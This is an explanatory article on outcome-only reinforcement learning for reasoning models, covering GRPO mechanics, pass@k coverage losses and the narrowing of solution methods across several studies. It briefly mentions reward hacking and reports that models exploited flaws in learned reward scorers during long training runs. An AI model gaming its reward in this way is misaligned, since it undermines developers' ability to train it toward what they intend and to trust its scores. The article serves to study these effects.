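# Outcome-only rewards in reasoning training: how they favour common solutions and neglect rare ones

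## How reasoning models are trained on right-or-wrong answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives its answer. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome-only reward depends only on whether the final answer passes a check, and is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training of this kind has greatly raised scores on mathematics and programming tests. However, researchers have also reported signs that a model trained this way may answer correctly more often on a single try but, over many tries, solve fewer different problems or solve them in fewer ways.

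The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for one stage in training a family of open language models. The verifier, a program or sometimes another model, decides whether an answer is correct. In mathematics it typically compares the final answer with a stored one, and in programming it runs the submitted code against tests.

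### One training step

Suppose the problem asks how many handshakes take place when ten people each shake hands once with everyone else. The model samples a group of eight complete responses, called rollouts, which differ because sampling involves chance. Two end in the right answer, 45. The other six end in wrong answers, such as 90, which counts every handshake twice. The verifier gives the two correct rollouts a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0.

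The current model generates all eight rollouts. This on-policy sampling separates RLVR from teaching by example, where a model imitates solutions that people or a stronger model wrote. A method that the model never produces earns no reward, so no update can strengthen it directly.

In symbols, the policy π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to problem x, and r(x, y) is the verifier's 1 or 0. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the objective in its standard form, as the expected reward:

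J = E[r(x, y)], averaged over training problems x and over responses y drawn from π

For a single problem, the average of a 1-or-0 reward is the chance p of a correct response. The objective is therefore only the model's average single-try accuracy on the training problems.

To raise J, the algorithm needs some idea of which rollouts did better than expected. An older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size to predict the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network and used the model's other attempts at the same problem as the yardstick. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each rollout an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it scored than its group:

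A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the handshake example, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a rollout's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

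With an outcome-only reward, every token (a word or a piece of one) in a rollout has the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a clumsy or mistaken step in a successful rollout as much as the step that solved the problem.

If only one of the eight rollouts had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so on a given problem GRPO reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rarer. But when all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group mean (0 or 1, respectively), so the numerator is 0 for every rollout and the standard deviation is also 0. The version of the formula in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) includes a tiny constant in the denominator, which makes the advantage 0 instead of an undefined 0/0.

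Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used the measured success rates of one mid-sized model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would be all correct or all incorrect. They also proved that GRPO's first update on a group points from the average failed rollout towards the average successful one, and is scaled by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest when half the group succeeds.

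### Why developers reward only the answer

DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made this training method famous. An AI researcher said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

The cleanest example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied GRPO to a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Each step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Over 10,400 steps, single-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run differed from the standard method in two small ways. First, the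 model received a second, equally weighted reward for putting its working and its answer between the required tags. Second, the system generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them across 16 updates, so most updates used rollouts from a slightly older copy of the model.

Developers rewarded only the answer partly because it is easy to check: contest and exam problems come with answers, and a short program can compare them with the model's. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes trying the main alternative, a process reward model, which scores each step of the working. The team abandoned it because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and harder to judge whether a step is correct. Human marking does not scale, and automatic marking may not be good enough. A learned scorer also needs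 retraining as the model changes, which takes more computing power and complicates the pipeline.

The developers also wanted a reward that was hard to exploit. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for their reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit the flaws in such scorers during long training runs. Lambert and colleagues had already found that, on a set of school word problems, training with the verifier's reward alone gave better test scores than adding a reward model's score to it.

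Shao and colleagues, however, found that step-by-step scoring beat outcome scoring on both of their benchmarks when they compared the two on a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, though learned models supplied the scores in both cases. So outcome-only rewards seem to have been adopted because they need fewer resources and are robust in large runs, even though a final mark carries much less information than marks along the way. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the reward is zero at every token except the last. DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore received one correctness mark for a response of up to 65,536 tokens. Its training problems also excluded mathematical proofs, because no simple rule could check whether a proof was right.

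DeepSeek's researchers also chose this kind of reward because they suspected that human-written reasoning would tie the model to human habits, and they expected that leaving the reasoning unconstrained would encourage diverse solutions. Other groups later reported a narrowing of solutions, which is hard to reconcile with that expectation.

### One try and many tries

Single-try accuracy is what the objective measures, and for someone who asks a question once it is also what matters. It says little about what a model can do with repeated attempts, which are useful wherever a verifier is on hand to pick out the correct one. For that, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response to a problem is correct with chance p, independently of the others, then all k fail with chance (1 − p)^k, and so

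pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With k = 1 this is just p. The pass@k of a whole test is the average over its problems.

The exact value of p is unknown, and using an observed success rate in its place gives results that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an unbiased estimator. The experimenter draws n responses, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. The estimate is 1 minus the probability that k responses picked at random from those n, without replacement, are all incorrect.

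Pass@1 and pass@k can diverge widely even on a test with two problems. Suppose model A solves the first problem with probability 0.10 and the second with probability 0.02, while model B solves the first with probability 0.90 and never solves the second.

| Tries (k) | Model A, pass@k | Model B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

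On one try Model B is more than seven times as accurate. Model A overtakes it at the fourteenth try, and by 256 tries Model A almost always solves both problems, since 1 − 0.98^256 is about 0.994 even for the harder one. Model B stays at half however long it runs. (The averaging has to come last. Model B's average accuracy of 45%, put straight into the formula, would give a pass@256 of practically 100%.)

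If both models were possible results of the same training run, Model B would have a much higher expected reward. Researchers disagree about whether real training moves models from something like A towards something like B, although Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions at large k.

A model's problem coverage is the share of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of tries. The number matters. If Model B's chance of solving the second problem on each try had been one in ten thousand instead of zero, its pass@256 there would still have been only 2.5%, and an experimenter with a budget of 256 samples would most likely have recorded the problem as unsolved. "Lost" therefore means out of reach within a budget, not necessarily impossible. Repeated sampling can also still improve results after training. According to the *Nature* supplement,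 the finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME with one try and 90.0% with 64.

### Problems solved and methods used

Coverage counts problems. It does not register how the model solves them, and a model can lose methods without losing a single problem.

The handshake problem has two easy methods. One multiplies ten people by nine partners and halves the result, because each handshake involves two people. The other lets the people arrive one at a time and adds up the new handshakes, 1 + 2 + … + 9. Both give 45. Suppose that before training a model gets 45 by multiplying on 30% of its tries and by adding on 10%, and gets the problem wrong on the other 60%. After training it multiplies correctly on 95% of tries and never adds. Its pass@1 has risen from 40% to 95%, its pass@k is higher at every k, and the problem counts as covered both before and after, even though the model has lost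 one of its two methods.

What has fallen is solution diversity, which is how evenly a model's correct responses are spread over solution modes. A solution mode is a group of correct responses that count as the same solution, here because they use the same method. (On problems with several acceptable answers, researchers can group by answer instead.)

The objective does not require this. A model that multiplied on 50% of tries and added on 45% would earn the same expected reward. Lochab and colleagues proved more generally that every policy that puts all its probability on correct responses maximises the objective, whether it always gives one response or spreads its probability evenly over all the correct ones. If training does drive models towards a single method, the cause must therefore lie in how the updates work.

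A model that loses a method may later be unable to solve problems that require it. Suppose the ten people in the puzzle arrive one by one, and each newcomer shakes hands only with the last three to arrive. Adding up the handshakes still works, since 0 + 1 + 2 plus seven threes is 24, but multiplying ten by nine and halving gives the wrong answer. A model that had stopped adding might fail here, or it might return to adding when its usual method fails, and only experiments can show which. The loss of a method and the loss of the ability to solve a problem should therefore be measured separately, because evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the other.

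Neither loss looks much like the usual picture of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training reward while doing worse at what its designers wanted. In the handshake example, every rewarded answer is right and the verifier has made no mistake. But if the designers also hoped for a model that finds uncommon solutions, the reward doesn't reflect that hope, because it is the same for the hundredth use of a common method as for the first use of a rare one. The questions are how far outcome-only training removes the base model's ability to solve some problems and use some methods, how it does so, and whether developers can prevent this without losing the gains in single-try accuracy.

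## Whether training reduces the number of problems a model can solve

Yue and colleagues started the dispute by giving RLVR-trained models and their base models the same problems hundreds of times and plotting pass@k for both. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens and hundreds. If training had taught a model to solve many problems that its base model could not, extra tries should not have closed the gap. The results therefore suggested that training had mostly made the models succeed more often on problems they could already solve, and had left them unable to solve some problems that their base models could.

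### The crossing curves

Most of the trained models came from other groups. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used four models that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO and only a correctness reward: Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They added two models known for high contest scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They also tested models on programming and on problems with diagrams. Those models had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation before RLVR, so "base model" in those comparisons means the model just before RLVR rather than a raw pretrained model.

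Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without the worked examples that researchers often show a base model. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens somewhat more likely, and with a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely ones. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger mathematics tests and 1,024 on small ones, such as the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems.

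On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128, a difference of about 24 problems. On the AIME, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B started up to nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind as k increased. Base models also overtook trained ones on programming problems and problems with diagrams.

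Comparing published models leaves open what in their training did the damage. Yue and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems with six algorithms: PPO, GRPO, DAPO (a modified GRPO) and three relatives called RLOO, ReMax and Reinforce++. On 821 held-out problems of the same kind, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%. The six trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of them were marginally above the base model. That is hardly a collapse. The fall came when the GRPO run went on for longer:

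| GRPO training steps | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems | pass@256, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Between steps 150 and 450, the model gained 3.2 points when given a single try and lost 4.4 points when given 256. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, nearly all of which the base model could already solve, coverage first rose by a point. Training length seems to matter more than which of these algorithms is used.

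Reduced randomness does not fully explain why the trained model solves fewer problems. Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its output was as unpredictable, token by token, as the base model's. Its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight also helped slightly, but the base model's pass@k still overtook the trained model's as k grew.

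Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's solutions were new. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for text that a model is more likely to produce. For two AIME problems, they drew 16 responses each from the 7-billion-parameter base model and its trained version, and scored them all with the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to those of the base model's most typical responses. From this, they concluded that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning paths.

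The perplexity analysis covers only two problems, and because perplexity is an average, it can hide a single unlikely step. In a 1,000-token solution, one decisive step to which the base model assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000 would raise the perplexity by less than 1%. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the trained model's text is, on the whole, the kind the base model produces, but weaker evidence that the base model would have found every solution.

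### Lucky guesses

When k is large, guessing can raise a model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random 1,024 times would be right at least once on about 64% of the problems. If base models guess more than trained ones do, their lead at large k could be an artefact of the scoring.

Yue and colleagues took several steps to account for guessing. They asked the 7-billion-parameter base model to answer the 2024 AIME problems without any working, and discarded those it occasionally got right (on fewer than 5% of tries), because their answers could be guessed. On the remaining 18 problems, the curves looked much the same as before. For each model, they then read every response with a correct answer to the hardest of the 18, those the model solved on fewer than 5% of its tries. The base model had solved seven such problems. One was ambiguous,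 and five of the other six had at least one sound derivation. The trained model had solved six, of which four had at least one sound derivation.

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the same check found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model had solved, and for 23 of 25 for the trained model. The base models also overtook their trained versions in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests. The numbers are small, but there is no evidence in them that the base model's lead came from lucky guesses.

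Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different view using a different metric, CoT-Pass@K. It counts a response as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the written working) are correct. It uses the usual pass@k estimator, but replaces the number of responses with correct answers with the number that meet both conditions. There were too many responses for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged the reasoning in each one several times. They reported results under three rules, which accepted the reasoning if at least one verdict, a majority or all of them were favourable.

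In a comparison of DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model, the base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially wide on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised the answers.

This corrects the first reading of the AIME curves, but the correction is narrower than the paper's title suggests. On two easier tests, MATH-500 and AMC23, training made little difference by the new metric, because the base model soon found sound solutions as well. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva containing many physics problems and free-form answers, while the model had trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Yue and colleagues also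 found their nine-point gap on Minerva, though with a different trained model, so guessing does not obviously explain that gap. The evidence covers one pair of models, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes. At K = 1,024, a few wrongly approved responses can turn a failure into a success.

The two sets of checks conflict less than they appear to. Yue and colleagues removed the problems most open to guessing, then asked whether each remaining hard problem had at least one sound solution among all the samples. A problem with one sound solution in 1,024 passes that test but adds only about 3% of a solved problem to CoT-Pass@32. It is quite possible that a base model produces at least one sound solution to most of its hard problems, even though most of its correct answers to them are reached by luck.

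### Problems lost and problems gained

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model surpass its base. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The team trained it for an unusually long time, using a version of GRPO with several measures to keep the model exploring. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team reported new reasoning patterns but acknowledged a loss in pass@k, and suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped too soon. On this view, coverage shrinks in fields such as mathematics, where the base model is already heavily trained, but can grow in others.

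Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, put ProRL and several other models to a stricter test. Their group includes four of the eight authors of the ProRL paper. A pass@k average can hide movement in both directions, so they sorted problems individually: solved by both the base and the trained model, only by the trained one (a gain), only by the base one (a loss), or by neither. They took thousands of samples per problem for most models, and 256 for OLMo-2-1B. These are five of the eight comparisons:

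| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumbered gains in all eight, but most problems that were solvable before training stayed solvable, and most that were unsolvable stayed unsolvable. For the two 14-billion-parameter models, the net loss was tiny. ProRL's large improvements in single-try accuracy came mostly on problems that its base model could already solve. For example, on one family of graph-colouring puzzles, it was right on 96% of first tries, compared with 12% for the base model, but with 2,048 tries both solved every puzzle.

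The raw counts also make training look more lopsided than it is, because ProRL's base model had solved about three times as many problems as it had failed on. The second version of ProRL lost 6.8% of the problems its base model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had not. In mathematics alone, it lost 4.4% and gained 6.6%. The total number of problems solved still fell, which is what matters to someone who runs the model many times with a verifier. But the proportions do not fit the idea that RLVR can only remove problems from the set a model can solve.

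Studies that follow a single run show more clearly when the losses happen. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO and tested it every 30 steps. By step 30, it could solve 13 new problems on OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad-level problems, but could no longer solve 22 that it had solved before training. By step 300, it had gained only five problems and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. On Minerva and the 2025 AIME, coverage rose slightly partway through training but ended below its starting level.

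Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same pattern with a different model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes, through about 7,500 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Over the last three-quarters of training, from epoch 5 to epoch 20, single-try accuracy (pass@1) averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

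Chen and colleagues also counted how many problems a model started or stopped being able to solve during training, using 976 problems from those two tests and the 2025 AIME. The base model had failed on 265 of them in 256 tries. After two epochs, the model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. By epoch 20 it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

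Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 300 tries can succeed in one batch of 256 and fail in the next without having changed. Chen and colleagues calculated how likely this is. If the true success rate is constant and the two batches contain c successes in total, the probability that all c fall in one particular batch is 50% for c = 1 but only about 3% for c = 5.

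This test supports the losses much more strongly than the gains. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five correct responses before training, while three of the 38 gained problems had at least five afterwards. Whatever a problem's success rate, the chance of at least five successes in a first batch and none in a second is below 1%, so among 976 problems noise alone should produce no more than about nine such losses and nine such gains. The losses are therefore real, but chance could explain the three gains. The evidence for the early gains is slightly stronger, since 68 of the 265 problems were solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints, but this can also happen by luck with a rarely solved problem.

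An experiment by Chen and colleagues provides better evidence that RLVR can increase the number of problems a model can solve. They argue that if a problem is solved at least once in eight rollouts, it will almost certainly be solved in 256 tries, so further training on it cannot increase coverage. They therefore trained the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO learns nothing from such groups, so their version instead made each failed response less likely. On the harder tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's, whereas it tended to fall more when training was restricted to problems with more successes.

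Even this result does not quite prove that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 tries will still fail eight tries in a row about 87% of the time. The "unsolved" training problems must therefore have included many that the model could solve occasionally, and some of the gain may have come from making rare successes more common. Chen and colleagues also trained each version only once. But the result does show that developers can improve single-try accuracy on some problems without the usual loss of coverage if they choose carefully which problems the model keeps practising.

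### Gains with outside help

Models trained on another model's solutions do better on pass@k. Yue and colleagues compared two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The one trained with RLVR showed the usual pattern. The other was trained to imitate long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a process known as distillation, and its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can add reasoning patterns from the teacher, while RLVR uses those the base model already has.

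However, their two models had learned from different data, which might explain some of the contrast. Wu and colleagues removed that difference by training the same base model on the same problems, once by imitating worked solutions and once with DAPO. Imitation kept or raised coverage on all six mathematics tests, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO solved 40.8% of the problems with a single try, against 36.0% for imitation. With 256 tries, DAPO solved 55.2%, against 66.9% for imitation and 63.2% for the base model.

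A small amount of such help may be enough for reinforcement learning itself to expand coverage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started each round of training by sampling every problem up to 256 times to see which ones the current model could solve and in how many tries. They picked ten problems that it solved only after many tries and ten that it just failed to solve, had a stronger model write solutions, and fine-tuned the current model on them. Then they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, mean pass@256 across five models and three mathematics tests was 9.8 points above the base models', compared with 0.5 points below after plain RLVR.

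According to Cai and colleagues, models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of the 538 problems on which the base models had failed. The number of unsolved problems fell by 188, which implies that the trained models failed on about 38 problems that the base models had solved. This ratio of gains to losses is far better than in the studies of plain RLVR.

The size of the effect is uncertain, though. For three of the five models, the counts of unsolved problems do not match the reported scores. For example, the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply about 53 unsolved problems, but the count is 86. Some baselines are also oddly low. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model that Wen and colleagues used to judge reasoning scored 15.2% on MATH-500 with one try, against 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the evaluation cut responses short or misread them, part of the improvement could come from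 better formatting.

*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) adds support using a similar method. It trained a model on only 128 problems that the base model could not solve, with guidance from a teacher that was gradually reduced by working backwards from the solution. This raised AIME pass@k at every k up to 256. In both experiments the first successes came with outside help, so neither tests outcome-only rewards alone. They do indicate that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the base model's coverage once it has something correct to reinforce.

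The results for plain RLVR in Cai and colleagues' own experiments varied widely. Across the 15 pairings of model and test, RLVR raised pass@256 in seven, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in two. Coverage of MATH-500 fell from 73.6% to 55.4% for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, while coverage of the 2025 AIME rose from 12.2% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B. Shrinkage looks common but not inevitable, even allowing for doubts about the baselines.

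### Problems are not types of problem

All these figures count individual problems. If a model can no longer solve 20 problems after training, those might be all the problems in one branch of mathematics or the hardest few in every branch, and pass@k would be the same.

Breakdowns by difficulty are the most informative evidence so far. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) grouped MATH-500 problems by how often the base model had solved them in 256 responses. After RLVR, success rates mostly held or rose on problems the base model had often solved, but many problems it had rarely solved no longer got any correct responses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise attributes the loss to boundary problems, which the base model rarely solves in a single try but can solve over many tries.

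*How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) sorted 156 tasks in writing circuit descriptions by the model's success rate before reinforcement learning. The tasks with success rates below 20% improved most on average, though ten tasks never succeeded in any test. This doesn't necessarily contradict the point above, because a group can improve on average while some of its tasks fall to zero. Tasks near the bottom also have the most room to improve, and some will do better on a second measurement because they were unlucky on the first. The very hard group consisted mainly of circuits that depend on their earlier states, and the easy group mainly of arithmetic and wiring, so difficulty was related to task type. The ten tasks that never succeeded, however, came from several categories.

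Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* for why the results vary with difficulty and subject. When they trained language models on a mixture of easy and hard problems, the models improved most on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did more to extend what the models could solve, but prolonged training on them made the models forget how to solve easier ones. A base model that is weak in a subject has little to forget, so the gains raise its pass@k. In mathematics, where the base model is already strong, forgetting can outweigh the gains. This would explain both ProRL's gains on unfamiliar tasks and the losses in mathematics.

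They also ran a small experiment in which they fully controlled the types. They first taught a network to recognise handwritten digits from a standard collection, showing it some digits far more often than others, and then trained it with GRPO. Coverage shrank when the GRPO training used mostly common digits or all digits equally. When it concentrated on the rare ones, coverage first grew and then declined as the network forgot the common ones. A network trained with GRPO from the start showed no such shrinkage. An image classifier is very different from a reasoning model, but the experiment shows that the types a model loses can depend on what it practises, and need not be the rare ones.

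Wu and colleagues came closest to comparing types of problem for language models when they tested ProRL and its base model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzle generators that each produce many instances of one task. At the largest number of samples, ProRL still did better than its base model on three tasks, including a harder version of graph colouring. It fell behind on three others: counting animals' legs, working out family relationships and a task involving powers of numbers. In leg counting, ProRL solved 28% of the puzzles on the first try against 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 tries the base model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. So training can increase or decrease the number of puzzles a model can solve in a given task, although ProRL still solved many puzzles in each task where it fell behind.

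Comparing broad subjects does not settle much either. The second version of ProRL lost a larger share of its base model's solved problems outside mathematics (9.8%) than within it (4.4%), which would be unexpected if shrinkage were confined to well-practised fields. But the 9.8% figure combines programming, science, factual questions and puzzles, and the number of samples varied between them. Chen and colleagues trained on problems from seven branches of mathematics, including algebra, geometry and number theory, but reported gains and losses by test, not by branch.

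There is fairly good evidence that long outcome-only training stops a model from solving some of the individual problems it used to solve only rarely. There is little evidence that it stops models from solving whole types of problem, only a few puzzle tasks on which one model got worse and an experiment with images. Nobody has yet shown that reasoning models lose the ability to do, say, geometry while keeping the ability to do algebra.

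## How training narrows the methods a model uses

Pass@k does not show when a model has lost methods, so researchers who want to detect this need a way to group correct responses by method. They also need a measure of variety that does not rise just because the model is right more often.

### Measuring diversity apart from accuracy

The obvious approach is to sample a fixed number of responses and count the distinct correct solutions among them. If P is the chance of a correct response and q_c is the share of correct responses that use solution mode c, the expected count over K tries is

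expected count = Σ [1 − (1 − P × q_c)^K], summed over the modes

The average number of distinct correct methods increases with the model's success rate, P, so it can rise even when the model comes to rely heavily on one method. Suppose a model solves the handshake problem on 10% of its tries, using multiplication and addition equally often. In eight tries, it will produce an average of 0.67 distinct correct methods. After training, it solves the problem on 90% of its tries, but nine in ten of its correct responses use multiplication. The average more than doubles to 1.53 because a model that is nearly always right has more chances to show each method it knows.

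d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, propose a measure that avoids this, called pairwise correct-mode diversity. It is the chance that two correct responses to the same problem, drawn at random, use different solution modes. The chance that both use mode c is q_c², so

pairwise diversity = 1 − Σ q_c²

For an even split between multiplying and adding, diversity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.50, and for a 90/10 split it is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. It is zero when every correct response uses the same mode, and 1 − 1/m when correct responses are split evenly over m modes. The formula does not include accuracy. Dividing 1 by (1 − diversity) gives the effective number of modes, which is 2 for the even split and about 1.2 for the 90/10 split.

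In practice, experimenters estimate the measure by comparing pairs of correct responses. If six of eight responses are correct, and five of those multiply while one adds, then 5 of the 15 possible pairs use different methods and the estimate is 0.33. A problem with fewer than two correct responses gives no estimate, so the average still depends partly on accuracy. As a model improves, harder problems start to qualify for the average, and part of any change may come from these new problems.

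Training logs usually record something else, token entropy, which is the model's average uncertainty about the next token. It is tempting to read a fall in token entropy as a loss of methods. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, show why that is unsafe. If p is the chance of a correct response, the entropy H of the whole response splits exactly into three parts:

H(response) = H(right or wrong) + p × H(response, given right) + (1 − p) × H(response, given wrong)

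The total can therefore fall because the model makes fewer kinds of mistake. Even the part that covers correct responses counts both different methods and different wordings of the same method. Token entropy splits in a similar way, but without the first term. It was higher in wrong responses than in right ones in all 12 comparisons. Training with the GTPO objective drove token entropy almost to zero a quarter of the way through, but the two models trained this way kept 84% and 86% of their base models' effective number of methods (calculated from entropy, not from pairs).

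### Tasks with several right answers

Sorting free-form solutions into methods usually takes a second model as judge, with all the errors that brings. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoided this by building ModeBench, a benchmark they released in October 2026, from tasks in which the program that checks an answer can also identify its solution mode. It has five domains:

| Domain | What the model must produce | What counts as a different solution | Known solutions per problem (average) |
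|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for three blank points, so that no two linked points match | A different set of colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | An expression that reaches a target from three given numbers | A different expression, ignoring swaps such as 3 + 6 for 6 + 3 | 4.5 |
| Python factors | A one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | A different list of divisors | 229 |
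| MathIR | A sequence of algebra steps that isolates x | A different series of equations along the way | 5 |
| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients that meets nutritional limits | A different set of ingredients | 18 |

A new mode in Countdown or MathIR is a new route to the same result, while in the other three domains it is a different answer. In Countdown, for example, 3, 6 and 9 can make 18 either as 3 + 6 + 9 or as 9 × 6 ÷ 3.

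The main test used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. In each domain, the model went through 384 training problems eight times, with 16 rollouts per problem and a reward of 1 for any valid solution. The researchers compared GRPO, Dr. GRPO (which does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation) and MaxRL (which gives each success more weight when successes are scarce). On 128 held-out problems per domain, pairwise diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and domain. The change was starkest in Python, where the model solved 73 of the 128 problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO. D'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a feedback loop in which training most often reinforces the modes that the model samples most often.

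The pattern held for two smaller models, although the size of the drop in diversity varied. Where diversity could be measured both before and after training, it fell by about 99% on average in a model with half a billion parameters, and by 51% to 65% in the two larger models. The number of distinct correct solutions sometimes rose over the same training, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Changing the smallest model's sampling temperature did not bring the other solutions back. After Dr. GRPO, its diversity stayed at or below 0.021 at all six temperatures tested between 0.5 and 2.0, in all four domains with enough correct responses to measure.

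ModeBench differs considerably from ordinary reasoning training. Its prompts call for only a final answer, so the benchmark measures variety in answers and action sequences, not in written reasoning. The smallest model is also an extreme case. In the Python domain, all five of its Dr. GRPO runs ended with one identical response to each problem, which looks more like a general breakdown than a preference for one method. The results also depend heavily on what counts as a different solution. For example, the benchmark counts two functions as separate solutions if one returns 2 as a divisor of 18 and the other returns 9. When the researchers merged such pairs on a harder set of Python problems, the gap between two trained versions of the smallest model shrank from 0.43 distinct solutions per problem to 0.08.

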